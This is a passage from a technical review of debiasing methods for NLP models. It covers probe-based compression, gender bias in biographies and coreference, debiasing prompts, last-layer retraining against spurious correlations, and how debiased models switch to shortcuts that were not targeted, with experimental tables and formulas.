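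The drop in compression to 1.70 may exaggerate the change in the encoder. The comparison with "original, non-scrubbed data" suggests that the probe for the scrubbed model also used scrubbed biographies. If so, gender was harder to extract partly because the input contained less information about it. A probe's score can depend heavily on the text used. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) opens with a scenario in which a gender probe separates "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor" perfectly but scores only 0.70 on realistic text, where 0.5 is chance. This doubt applies less to the retraining result, because the new output layer was trained on unscrubbed biographies.

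Orgad and colleagues used Mendelson and Belinkov's probing code, so their compression values are probably also too high in absolute terms, like those in the inference experiments. A well-calibrated probe that gets 68.8% of balanced yes/no labels right can't reach a compression above about 1.6. Dividing 1.70 by 1.44 to correct for the suspected mix of units gives a more plausible 1.18.

Oversampling had the opposite effect on the encoder. Compression rose from 4.12 to 8.52, and after retraining the model was more biased than the undebiased one on both measures. Orgad and colleagues suggest that repeating the same few biographies encourages the model to learn correlations between gender and profession. But the pretrained encoder started at 10.12, so oversampling may instead have reduced how much gender information the encoder lost during fine-tuning.

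Orgad and colleagues conclude that compression can be used to detect superficial debiasing before anyone retrains the model. It correctly identified subsampling as superficial, since compression stayed within half a standard deviation of the undebiased model's. Across all occupation models, compression explained 20% of the variance in the sufficiency gap before retraining and 57% after. The fit improved after retraining for eight of nine bias measures. But the models come from only four kinds of training data, and the scrubbed and oversampled ones, at the two extremes, probably account for much of the fit. In a replication with DeBERTa, another language model, compression explained only 25% of the variance in the sufficiency gap after retraining.

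### Coreference: debiasing that mostly holds

Orgad and colleagues repeated the tests on coreference resolution, the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. They trained on OntoNotes, a general corpus, and tested on WinoBias, which contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy" in versions that fit or contradict gender stereotypes. They measured bias as the difference in F1, a standard accuracy score, between the two versions.

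Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each training example with male entities changed to female ones. Anonymization removes names. Orgad and colleagues tested retraining by freezing RoBERTa and training the rest of the model again on the original corpus.

| Training data | Compression | F1 difference before retraining | F1 difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
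| Anonymized | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Augmented | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Anonymized and augmented | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

Augmentation lowered both compression and the F1 difference. After retraining, augmentation alone kept about 55% of its improvement over the undebiased model, and augmentation combined with anonymization kept about 76%. Accuracy on ordinary OntoNotes text rose slightly. Anonymization alone did not help, and after retraining it was significantly worse than no debiasing.

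The probe in this experiment takes the vector for a profession word, with the pronouns in the sentence masked, and predicts whether the profession is stereotypically male or female. Orgad and colleagues evaluated it on professions it had not yet been trained on, so that it could not rely on memorising them. The biography probe, by contrast, predicts a person's gender, which the text often states outright. An encoder that represents this fact is not necessarily biased, but factual gender and stereotypes are hard to separate. *GKnow* (2026) cites evidence that models' representations entangle the two, and that debiasing can damage the factual knowledge.

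The difference between the probes may help explain why augmentation held up better than subsampling. On the profession words, the pretrained RoBERTa had a compression of 0.96, so the probe did no better than guessing. Fine-tuning on ordinary text raised the compression to 1.98, so augmentation only had to keep fine-tuning from adding the stereotypes. Gender in biographies was already easy to extract before fine-tuning, so subsampling would have had to remove it, and training on balanced data with an ordinary loss doesn't require the model to do that.

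### BLIND: less extractable without gender labels

*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) used a version of debiased focal loss, one of the losses that had made word overlap easier to extract, but it made gender and race harder to extract. The method needs no information about gender or race. While the main model trains, a small linear classifier called the success detector receives the main model's vectors and predicts whether that model will get each example right. The probability that the detector gives to the actual outcome, right or wrong, replaces the bias-only model's probability in the focal loss, so examples with a predictable outcome get less weight.

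The reasoning is that if a simple classifier can predict from the vector alone whether the model will succeed, the model is probably using a simple shortcut on that example. The detector's own loss doesn't update the encoder. Orgad and Belinkov also tried a version in which the detector predicts gender or race instead of success.

For BERT on the biographies, BLIND lowered the correlation between gaps in true-positive rates and the share of women from 0.81 to 0.69, and accuracy from 86.4% to 82.6%. Using gender labels instead lowered the correlation to 0.60 and accuracy to 83.4%. On tweets, where the task was sentiment and the protected attribute was race, the average gap in true-positive rates fell from 0.267 to 0.240 with BLIND and to 0.124 with race labels.

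Orgad and Belinkov then probed BERT's vectors for gender on the biographies and race on the tweets. Compression tended to fall as the exponent $\gamma$ rose in both versions of the method, but the results were noisy. Mendelson and Belinkov had found the opposite trend for word overlap.

The success detector does not seem to be detecting gender or race specifically. It was right 85% of the time on biographies and 76% on tweets, but always predicting success would have been right about 83% and 76% of the time, because that is how often the main model classified correctly. In practice, BLIND mostly gives less weight to examples the main model already gets right, and Orgad and Belinkov also attribute much of its effect to this.

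It is also uncertain whether the encoder lost gender and race information in particular. Training collapsed at the strongest settings, and an encoder that had lost information in general would also have lower compression. A probe for an unrelated property would have helped rule out this general loss. Orgad and Belinkov also did not run a retraining test, so it is unknown whether the improvement would persist with a new output layer trained on biased data.

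### Why gender and word overlap behave differently

Orgad and Belinkov suggest that the results differ because Mendelson and Belinkov modelled the biased features explicitly, whereas BLIND uses demographics or success as a proxy. This can't be the whole explanation, since overlap also became more extractable even when the bias-only model had no overlap features.

What the helper model predicts may be more important. In the inference experiments, the bias-only model predicts the task label, so the ideal main model has to offset its predictions and may need to track the cue to do so. The demographic version of Orgad and Belinkov's method has no such requirement. Its weight $w(x)$ depends on how easily the detector can predict gender from biography $x$, but not on the person's profession. For a given biography, the expected loss is

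$$-\,w(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log m(y\mid x)$$

where $m$ is the main model. The best $m(y\mid x)$ is $p(y\mid x)$ whatever the weight, so the main model has nothing to offset. BLIND's own weight does depend on the label, through whether the prediction is right, but it does not penalise one particular cue. This is an argument from the formulas, and no experiment has tested it directly.

Joshi and colleagues' distinction between cues a task needs and irrelevant ones may also matter, since a model can usually recognise a surgeon's biography without knowing the surgeon's gender. Consistent with this, ordinary fine-tuning made gender harder to extract from RoBERTa on biographies, lowering compression from 10.12 to 4.12, but made word overlap easier to extract from BERT. The distinction can't explain everything either, because debiased focal loss left exclamation marks, which Joshi and colleagues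 treat as irrelevant, as extractable as before.

Debiasing by changing the training data needs no bias-only model, but its results still vary. Oversampling doubled the extractability of gender, while subsampling left it roughly unchanged, as it had for word overlap in Joshi and colleagues' experiment. Whether debiasing raises or lowers extractability seems to depend on the combination of feature, starting encoder and method.

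### Debiasing prompts in generative models

People often try to reduce bias in today's generative models by adding instructions to the prompt. These instructions don't change the model's weights, so they can't remove an association from them, and the original behaviour can return as soon as someone leaves the instructions out. It is unclear how well the instructions suppress the bias while they are in the prompt.

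Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, measured gender bias in four open-weight models, including two sizes of Llama 3, using WinoBias sentences. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model picked that occupation as the referent of a male pronoun than of a female one. They did this first with the bare sentence, using the model's next-token probabilities, and then with a multiple-choice prompt. The two sets of biases correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. Both sets were measured from the models' outputs, without a probe, so the study shows that biases persist from one way of querying a model to another but does not locate them in hidden states.

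The table shows the effect of several debiasing prompts on Llama 3 8B. The average bias is the mean size of the difference across occupations, and the correlation is with the biases on bare sentences.

| Prompt | Average bias (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.79 | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.83 | 0.96 |
| Model explains possible stereotypes before answering | 29.03 | 0.97 |
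| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.67 | 0.69 |
| "All" members of some occupations are of the atypical gender | 18.05 | −0.62 |
| "Most" members are of the atypical gender | 9.33 | −0.47 |

The correlation measures the pattern of the biases, not their size. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1, so a value of 0.96 does not by itself mean that a prompt failed. But the instruction and explanation prompts also hardly improved the average bias. The placeholder prompt worked well on this model but left the correlation at 0.88 to 0.95 on the other three. The negative correlations mean that the prompts about atypical genders partly reversed the stereotypes rather than removing them.

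A method that works on a simple test may also fail in realistic use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that anti-bias prompts failed in a hiring task once the researchers added details such as a company's name and culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in tests that included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, reduces gender bias in five open-weight models. They examined the models' hidden states as well as their answers. Each question offers a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one and "unknown", which is always correct. Reasoning raised the share of "unknown" answers from 43% to 76% for Llama 3 8B on one benchmark, but lowered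 it from 85% to 68% on another for QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason.

Pearman and colleagues' probes predict which of the three kinds of answer the model chose, not anyone's gender or whether an occupation is stereotypically male. Fidelity, their term for the agreement between probe and model, was high in most layers both with and without reasoning. They conclude that gender bias remains in the hidden states and that the mitigation is superficial.

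The probes provide little support for that conclusion. In their main text, Pearman and colleagues describe the input as hidden states from the reasoning, but in their appendix they describe it as the hidden state at the answer token, after the model has chosen. That hidden state is likely to encode the choice whatever the reason for it, so high fidelity there would not be evidence of bias. Pearman and colleagues also mention possible leakage. Reasoning changed fidelity in different directions. Fidelity fell from 100% to 85% in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark and rose from 51% to 93% in one layer of the 32B version on another, with only about 40 test questions in each case.

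Better evidence comes from changing hidden states and measuring the effect on answers. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) identified directions in several open-weight models' hidden states that represent how expert the user is, and confirmed that shifting the hidden states along these directions changes the model's behaviour. A user's gender, race and socioeconomic status affected this representation even when the answers showed no gap between groups. This association can therefore affect behaviour, although tests of behaviour alone had missed it.

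A model can represent race more weakly and still be more biased. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that, when the context was ambiguous, models trained to follow human values represented race less in their early layers than versions without that training. The same models showed more racial stereotypes in word-association tasks, probably because their safeguards against racial bias don't activate when the model doesn't represent race. Strengthening the representation of race in the early layers reduced the stereotypes.

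## Robust training compared with retraining only the last layer

If an encoder represents both the task-relevant features and the shortcut, an output layer that weights them correctly is enough for robust predictions. In the biography experiments, gender bias returned when researchers retrained the output layer on biased data. Retraining it on balanced data might likewise make a biased model robust. Two papers from 2022 make a strong case that it does, mainly with image classifiers but also with BERT on two text datasets.

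### Worst-group accuracy and group DRO

Both papers group examples by label and cue, and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. For the negation cue in MultiNLI, each of the three labels can occur with or without a negation word in the hypothesis, which makes six groups. The training split has 11,158 contradictions with a negation word, but only 1,521 entailments and 1,992 neutral pairs with one. A model that predicted contradiction whenever the hypothesis contained a negation word, and was otherwise perfect, would be right on 98.3% of the training split, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

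In the other text dataset, CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not. The cue is whether a comment mentions a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. In the training data, about 16% of comments with such a mention are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains the whole model to reduce the loss on its worst group:

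$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g}\left[\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right]$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, and $C$ is a constant that researchers tune. The last term gives small groups extra priority, because a model can memorise a small group and still fail on new examples from it. It adds $C/39$ for entailments with a negation word, but only about $C/240$ for contradictions without one.

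In practice, training uses a softer version of the maximum. It gives more weight to groups with a high loss and adjusts the weights as training proceeds. If the model starts to treat "never" as proof of contradiction, its loss on entailments with negation rises, and that group gets more weight. The method requires a cue label for every training example.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose a cheaper method, deep feature reweighting, which doesn't change the encoder after ordinary training:

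1. Train the whole model on the original data with the ordinary loss.
2. Discard the output layer and freeze the encoder.
3. Build a balanced sample from held-out data by keeping all of the smallest group and drawing equally many examples from each other group. The MultiNLI validation set has 613 entailments with negation, so a balanced sample has 6 × 613 = 3,678 pairs.
4. Train a new linear output layer on the frozen vectors of that sample, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
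5. Repeat with ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

This is the same operation as the retraining test, but with balanced data in place of the original biased data.

A hypothetical encoder with only two outputs shows why it can work. Suppose there are two equally common labels, contradiction and non-contradiction. The first output, $u$, is the intended evidence. It is 1 or −1 and points to the correct label in 80% of examples. The second, $v$, is 1 if the hypothesis has a negation word and −1 if not, and it points to the correct label in 95% of the training data. If the two are independent given the label, logistic regression on plenty of training data learns

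$$\text{score} = \log\frac{0.80}{0.20}\,u + \log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,v \approx 1.39\,u + 2.94\,v$$

and predicts contradiction when the score is positive. The negation term is always larger, so it decides every prediction. For a non-contradiction with a negation word and correct intended evidence, the score is −1.39 + 2.94 = 1.55, which is wrong. The model is 95% accurate on average and 0% accurate in the groups where negation misleads.

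In balanced data, negation matches the correct label only half the time, so its weight becomes $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$. The same sentence pair now scores −1.39 and is classified correctly. Accuracy is 80% in every group, although average accuracy on data like the training set falls from 95% to 80%. The encoder has not changed, so a probe could still detect negation perfectly, and training another output layer on the original data would restore the weight of 2.94.

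### Does ordinary training learn the intended features?

Reweighting an encoder's features can only help if the encoder has learned the intended ones despite the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds. A network trained on pictures whose background matched the bird 95% of the time had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures but 93.7% on birds against plain grey. A network trained with balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the grey pictures. A network trained on pictures whose background always matched the bird still scored 94% on grey, but only 38.4% on ordinary pictures.

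Much of this ability comes from pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) gave a pretrained ResNet-50 a new output layer without training its encoder on Waterbirds, and the model reached 88.2%. MultiNLI is a better test of what a model learns during fine-tuning. There, a new output layer reached only 37.4% on pretrained BERT, compared with 73.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

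### Group DRO before and after a new output layer

Izmailov and colleagues trained encoders in several ways, then applied deep feature reweighting to each, which replaces the output layer with one trained on balanced data. If robust training produces better features, its advantage should remain after this step. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for BERT. Early stopping means keeping the version of the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

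| Training of the encoder | MultiNLI, original output layer | MultiNLI, new output layer | CivilComments, original output layer | CivilComments, new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.5 | 72.6 | 61.0 | 78.8 |
| Labels sampled equally | 68.0 | 72.2 | 63.4 | 78.5 |
| Groups sampled equally | 62.0 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 79.3 |
| Group DRO | 70.1 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 80.2 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 73.5 | 73.3 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

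With the original output layers, group DRO with early stopping beats ordinary training by 6.0 points on MultiNLI and 19.4 on CivilComments. Giving the ordinary encoder a new output layer recovers 5.1 and 17.8 of those points. On Waterbirds, a new output layer raises ordinary training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO goes from 90.6% to 90%. Across the datasets, robust training's advantage with new output layers is at most 1 to 2 points. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mostly by learning a better output layer.

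The CivilComments results fit this conclusion. Without early stopping, group DRO scores 70.6% instead of 80.4%, but training a new output layer raises the score to 80.2%. The encoder still contained the necessary information, but the original output layer had become worse at using it.

The comparison is too coarse to show that the encoders are equally good. Retraining lowered the early-stopped CivilComments model's score from 80.4% to 77.3%, so the new output layer was at least three points worse than the best one for that encoder. An error that large could hide a difference of one or two points between encoders. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not find the best linear classifier.

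Their group DRO model may also have been weak on MultiNLI. Kirichenko and colleagues report 77.7% for group DRO on that dataset, 74.7% for deep feature reweighting and 65.9% for ordinary training. Retraining the output layer therefore recovers about three-quarters of group DRO's gain over ordinary training, and better features could account for the rest. On CivilComments, which they score over 16 overlapping groups, reweighting reaches 70.1% and group DRO 69.9%, up from 55.6% for ordinary training. Reweighting also lowers average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%, the same kind of loss as in the two-feature example.

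Izmailov and colleagues did not test product of experts, confidence regularization or contrastive training, so their result does not extend to every debiasing method. The choice of pretrained model mattered more than any method they tested. DeBERTa-Large reached 81.2% on MultiNLI with ordinary training alone and 84.8% with a new output layer.

### What happens to the cue itself

The scores so far measure how well a linear layer can use the intended features. Izmailov and colleagues also trained linear layers on balanced data to predict the cue, which in MultiNLI is negation. The table gives worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI for predicting the label and for predicting negation, before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Chance is 33% for the label and 50% for negation.

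| Model | Negation, before | Negation, after | Label, before | Label, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 69.9 | 83.6 | 37.4 | 73.8 |
| BERT-Large | 57.6 | 81.0 | 34.4 | 76.6 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 77.0 | 80.0 | 58.5 | 82.3 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 66.4 | 68.3 | 61.8 | 84.8 |

Fine-tuning made both the label and negation easier to decode. The increase for the label is large in every model. The increase for negation is large in the two BERT models, which agrees with Mendelson and Belinkov's compression results, but it is only 1.9 points in DeBERTa-Large, which could be noise.

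On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, training made gender harder to decode in many of the models. Joshi and colleagues' distinction would predict this difference, since negation can change the correct label of a sentence pair, whereas a person's gender doesn't change whether "blond" is the correct label. But the background in Waterbirds is also irrelevant to the label, and training did not consistently make it harder or easier to decode.

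A new output layer still did well when the cue was easier to decode. When Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT-Base with moderate weight decay, a penalty on large weights, accuracy at predicting negation rose from 83.6% to 90.1%. Worst-group accuracy rose slightly with a new output layer, from 73.8% to 74.6%, but fell with the original one, from 66.1% to 63.2%. This is a single comparison without error bars, but the result is what one would expect if robustness depends on how the output layer weights the cue.

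The MultiNLI figures all come from ordinarily trained models, but Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, also studied robustly trained image classifiers. They probed for the shortcut cue within each class. On Waterbirds, a linear probe detected the background with 85.0% accuracy after ordinary training and 84.6% on average across seven methods for reducing shortcuts, including group DRO.

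### Two readings of the same result

One reading is that removing the cue is unnecessary, because ordinary training already learns the intended features and a few thousand balanced examples are enough to weight them properly. Retraining only the last layer then gives results close to those of a method that retrains the whole model. This is a good argument for a model whose output layer stays fixed after the correction. Leaving the cue in place also avoids the risk of erasing one that the task needs, such as negation.

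The other reading is that training a new output layer would be enough to bring the shortcut back. Izmailov and colleagues did not test this, because they retrained only on data in which the correlation was broken. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing it in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They separately varied the group balance in the data used to train the whole model and in the held-out data used to retrain its output layer. The minority groups ranged from 5% of the size of the majority groups to equal size.

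Retraining the output layer on data that was better balanced than the original training data improved worst-group accuracy, and retraining it on less balanced data lowered it. On CivilComments, the result was very close to that of a whole model trained on data with the new balance. An encoder trained on balanced data therefore gave little protection when the output layer was retrained on biased data. These encoders weren't trained with group DRO, but if group DRO also works mainly through the output layer, its robustness should be just as easy to lose.

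The cue may also regain influence over predictions without retraining. Lu and Ji estimated the direction that separates images with different cue values within a class, tripled each image's component along it, and applied the original output layer. On CelebA, where the cue is gender, worst-group accuracy fell from 81.7% to 57.2% for deep feature reweighting and from 82.6% to 58.9% for group DRO, while random directions had almost no effect. So these output layers probably still gave gender some weight.

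However, part of the estimated direction also separates the labels, and amplifying that part could cause errors by itself. When Lu and Ji removed that part completely, the average drop across methods on CelebA shrank from 32.2 points to 1.9. Because gender and hair colour are correlated, this may also have removed some of the cue, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop the cue caused.

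### The need for data that breaks the correlation

Deep feature reweighting doesn't need cue labels for the original training data, but it needs a held-out set with known cues and enough examples where the cue points to the wrong label. Researchers can find negation with a word list, but they can't balance the set for a cue they haven't identified. Balancing for negation also leaves other shortcuts, such as word overlap, as predictive as before or more so.

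Retraining only the last layer also fails if the encoder never learned the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network, without pretraining, on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and the intended feature, a car or truck, in the bottom half. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%, and a new output layer could not recover the vehicle well. When they matched in 99% of training images, a new output layer could recover it well, so even a few exceptions in the training data can make a large difference.

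Izmailov and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that shortcuts are not a serious problem. An ordinarily trained model may represent the intended features well, but it still makes shortcut-based errors until someone corrects the output layer.

### Whitening and the scale of a feature

A new output layer's reliance on a cue depends on more than how well the cue predicts the label. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the usual penalty on large weights favours features that vary a lot. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the representation along direction $k$, and $v_k$ is the weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance, the penalty is

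$$\tau\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\tau$ sets its strength. Suppose the encoder in the two-feature example produced 5 and −5 for negation instead of 1 and −1. A weight of 0.59 would then have the same effect as 2.94 did before, at a twenty-fifth of the penalty. Cues that vary strongly are therefore cheap for an output layer to use.

Whitening removes this advantage because it gives every direction the same variance. Holstege and colleagues analysed a synthetic case in which the intended feature almost determines the label, while the cue matches the label 90% of the time and has a scale five times larger. With more noise features than training examples, their formula gives weights after whitening of about 0.97 for the intended feature and 0.004 for the cue, so a cue value of 5 adds only about 0.02 to the score.

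Whitening the vectors before training a new output layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, without cue labels or balanced groups. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI with either BERT or a newer DeBERTa model. Combining whitening with deep feature reweighting helped only on Waterbirds. For MultiNLI, Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple, high-variance feature, and that the task may need negation.

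Whitening also can't help if the cue is the better predictor. In the two-feature example, logistic regression with plenty of data and no penalty makes the same predictions before and after whitening because, like a linear probe, it can undo the rescaling. Whitening reduces the need for balanced data with some image cues, but there is no sign yet that it does so with negation.

Whitening could also change the result of the retraining test, because whether a new output layer follows the shortcut may depend partly on the cue's scale and the penalty used in retraining. For the same reason, two encoders could give different results even if a probe detects the cue equally well in both.

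## Switching to a shortcut that was not targeted

Most of the experiments so far follow one cue at a time, but a dataset usually contains several. A model that stops using one cue must base its predictions on something else, which may be another cue. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this when debiasing BERT against word overlap lowered its score on a test of hypothesis-only patterns.

Suppose researchers debias an inference model against word overlap and it still does badly on new data. The model may have switched to relying more on another cue, such as negation. It may instead have relied on negation just as much before debiasing, but nobody had tested for it. Or it may have overcorrected and now treat overlap as evidence against entailment. To tell switching apart from an old, untested shortcut, researchers must measure the model's reliance on the other cue before and after debiasing,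 so they need to know what that cue is. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) solved this problem in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* by planting both cues themselves.

### Six tasks with a targeted cue and a hidden one

In each of the six tasks, BERT answers a yes/no question about a pair of sequences. Three tasks use sequences of ten numbers. In the easiest, the model decides whether the first number of one sequence is greater than the first number of the other. In the next, it compares the sums of the first five numbers. In factorization, it decides whether the sum of the first five numbers in either sequence is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three tasks use English sentences. In one, the model decides whether two words are synonyms or antonyms, in another whether a statement with "and" and "or" follows from a list of facts, and in the last which person a pronoun refers to.

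The targeted cue is a single token or word, and the hidden cue is a form of overlap. In the number tasks, the number 1 appears somewhere in examples with one label and the number 2 in examples with the other. For the hidden cue, a match between the last numbers of the two sequences points to one label, and a match between the second-to-last numbers points to the other. In the synonym task, replacing "hate" in "What the group hate most is the illness" with "like" is a sign of entailment, and replacing it with "love" is a sign of non-entailment. For the hidden cue, each sentence begins with "What we think" or "What we believe", and matching openings are a sign of entailment. Some examples contain neither cue, and the task itself always determines the label.

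Ravichander and colleagues debiased BERT with example reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization. The bias-only probabilities depended only on the targeted cue and were 0.5 when it was absent, so the methods had no information about the hidden cue.

To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how often the model's prediction $y'$ is the label that a cue points to. They made the targeted cue $w_1$, the hidden cue $w_2$ and the task feature $t$ independent of one another, so that

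$$p(y' \mid w_1) = \sum_{t}\sum_{w_2} p(y' \mid w_1, w_2, t)\,p(w_2)\,p(t)$$

A model that ignores the cue scores 0.5, one that always follows it scores 1, and one that always goes against it scores 0. The score measures reliance on the cue from the model's predictions, without a probe.

### What happened to the hidden cue

Reliance on the targeted cue was between 0.85 and 0.99 in ordinary BERT. Reweighting and product of experts reduced it to between 0.47 and 0.50 in every task. The table shows reliance on the hidden cue, and accuracy on test examples that contain neither cue, averaged over five training runs.

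| Task | Hidden cue: ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization | Accuracy without cues: ordinary (%) | Best debiased model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Sums | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 | 83.0 | 80.8 |
| Factorization | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Synonyms | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
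| Logic | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Pronouns | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 | 50.2 | 51.1 |

Factorization is the clearest case. Reweighting cut BERT's reliance on the targeted cue from 0.979 to 0.501 but raised its reliance on the hidden cue from 0.687 to 0.995. The drop alone would look like complete success. Without either cue, accuracy was 0.499 before and after reweighting, so BERT had learned no arithmetic and had only changed which cue it followed. On a challenge set where the targeted cue always misleads but the hidden one still works, ordinary BERT would get almost everything wrong, while the reweighted model would get about 99% right and appear highly robust.

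The reweighting formula does not prevent this switch. It gives almost no weight to examples with the targeted cue and halves the weight of those without it, so training relies mostly on examples without the targeted cue. In those examples, the hidden cue still predicts the label as well as before, and it is much easier to learn than divisibility by 13.

Ordinary BERT's score of 0.687 suggests that it already used the hidden cue, probably as a fallback when the targeted one was absent. Debiasing may then have increased the model's reliance on this cue rather than made it learn a new one. Ravichander and colleagues did not probe the representations or retrain the output layer, so it is unclear which part of the model changed.

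How far a model switched depended partly on whether it could do the task. In the three tasks where ordinary BERT scored below 70% without cues, reweighting and product of experts both pushed reliance on the hidden cue above 0.99. In the greater-number task, which BERT did well, reliance reached only about 0.60. But being able to do the task was not enough to prevent switching. After reweighting, BERT got 80.1% of the sums right without a cue, yet when the hidden cue was present, its predictions followed it 90.4% of the time.

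Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the hidden cue in all 12 comparisons. Confidence regularization increased it in three tasks but lowered it in the other three (sums, logic and pronouns), so Ravichander and colleagues' statement that debiasing consistently increases this reliance holds only for the first two methods. Confidence regularization doesn't down-weight examples, which may be why it is less likely to shift the model to a substitute cue. It was also less reliable at reducing reliance on the targeted cue. That reliance stayed at 0.683 in the pronoun task and fell to 0.418 in the synonym task, where the model went against the cue more often than it followed it. The synonym result is a mild overcorrection, measured on only 476 test examples.

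### Hard tasks without a second cue

Ravichander and colleagues also trained models on data that contained no cue other than the targeted one. If switching to another cue were the only obstacle, debiased models should have learned the task from this data. Debiasing had its intended effect in the greater-number task, where reweighting raised accuracy on examples without cues from 86.7% to 95.5% and product of experts raised it to 95.2%.

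This did not happen on the other tasks. On factorization and pronouns, every debiased model scored between 49.9% and 52.8%, even though reliance on the targeted cue dropped to between 0.49 and 0.59. On the remaining three tasks, no debiased model beat ordinary BERT, and product of experts lowered accuracy on sums from 85.3% to 69.8%.

The researchers used Voita and Titov's online code to measure how hard each task is to learn. Factorization took 16,426 bits for a test set of 16,417 yes/no labels, so the model did no better than guessing. The greater-number task took only 3,877 bits for a test set of about the same size. The sentence tasks used 476 examples each, and logic took 477 bits and pronouns 480. That is probably too few examples, since BERT solves the logic task almost perfectly with 20,000 training examples.

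Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing alone won't help models with complex reasoning. Their results support only the narrower claim that removing a shortcut doesn't help if the model can't learn the task from the available data. The training sets had only 2,080 examples for pronouns and 5,000 for factorization, so a larger dataset or a stronger model might have given a different result.

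### Label noise, a newer model and planted cues

In another experiment on the synonym task, both cues matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers assigned wrong labels to between 10% and 50% of the examples. As the noise increased, ordinary BERT and models trained with confidence regularization relied more on the targeted cue, while models trained with reweighting or product of experts relied more on the hidden one. Models trained with filtering, which deletes every training example that contains the targeted cue, relied on the hidden cue most. Natural datasets contain labelling errors, so switching could be a bigger problem there than in the clean versions of these tasks.

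Ravichander and colleagues report that the conclusions also hold for DeBERTa-large, but they tested it only on the three sentence tasks. In the figure with these results, the axis label refers to the targeted cue but the caption refers to the hidden one, so it is unclear whether the comparison shows that DeBERTa switched to an untargeted shortcut or only that debiasing worked on the targeted cue.

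The researchers acknowledge that they planted the cues and used at most two per dataset, whereas natural data may have many. Natural cues may also be harder to learn than a matching number in a fixed position. These experiments show that two common debiasing methods can cause almost complete switching, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

### Thousands of word cues at once

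One possible response is to target every cue of a certain type. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried this with single words. They looked for a weight $q_i$ for each training example $i$ such that no common word predicts the label:

$$\frac{\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{example } i \text{ contains the word and has label } y]}{\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{example } i \text{ contains the word}]} = \frac{1}{K}$$

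for every word and every one of the $K$ labels. They included all words that appeared at least 100 times, which gave 3,866 words in SNLI. No set of weights satisfies all these conditions exactly, so an optimiser looked for the closest fit.

Balancing even one word across labels may require large changes to the weights. In the SNLI training set, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 examples with other labels. To balance this word alone, those 13 examples would need two-thirds of the total weight of examples containing it, so each would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. The model would still have only 13 different examples with "nobody" that are not contradictions to train on.

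Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the weighted data. To test for bias, they took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label and split the test examples containing them into those with the word's associated label and those with a different label. If the model ignores the words, it should be equally accurate on both groups. A permutation test gives the p-value, the probability of an accuracy gap at least as large as the one observed if errors fell at random. The table shows the largest p-value from three training runs. Imbalance is the average difference between a label's expected share and its actual share among examples with a given word or word pair.

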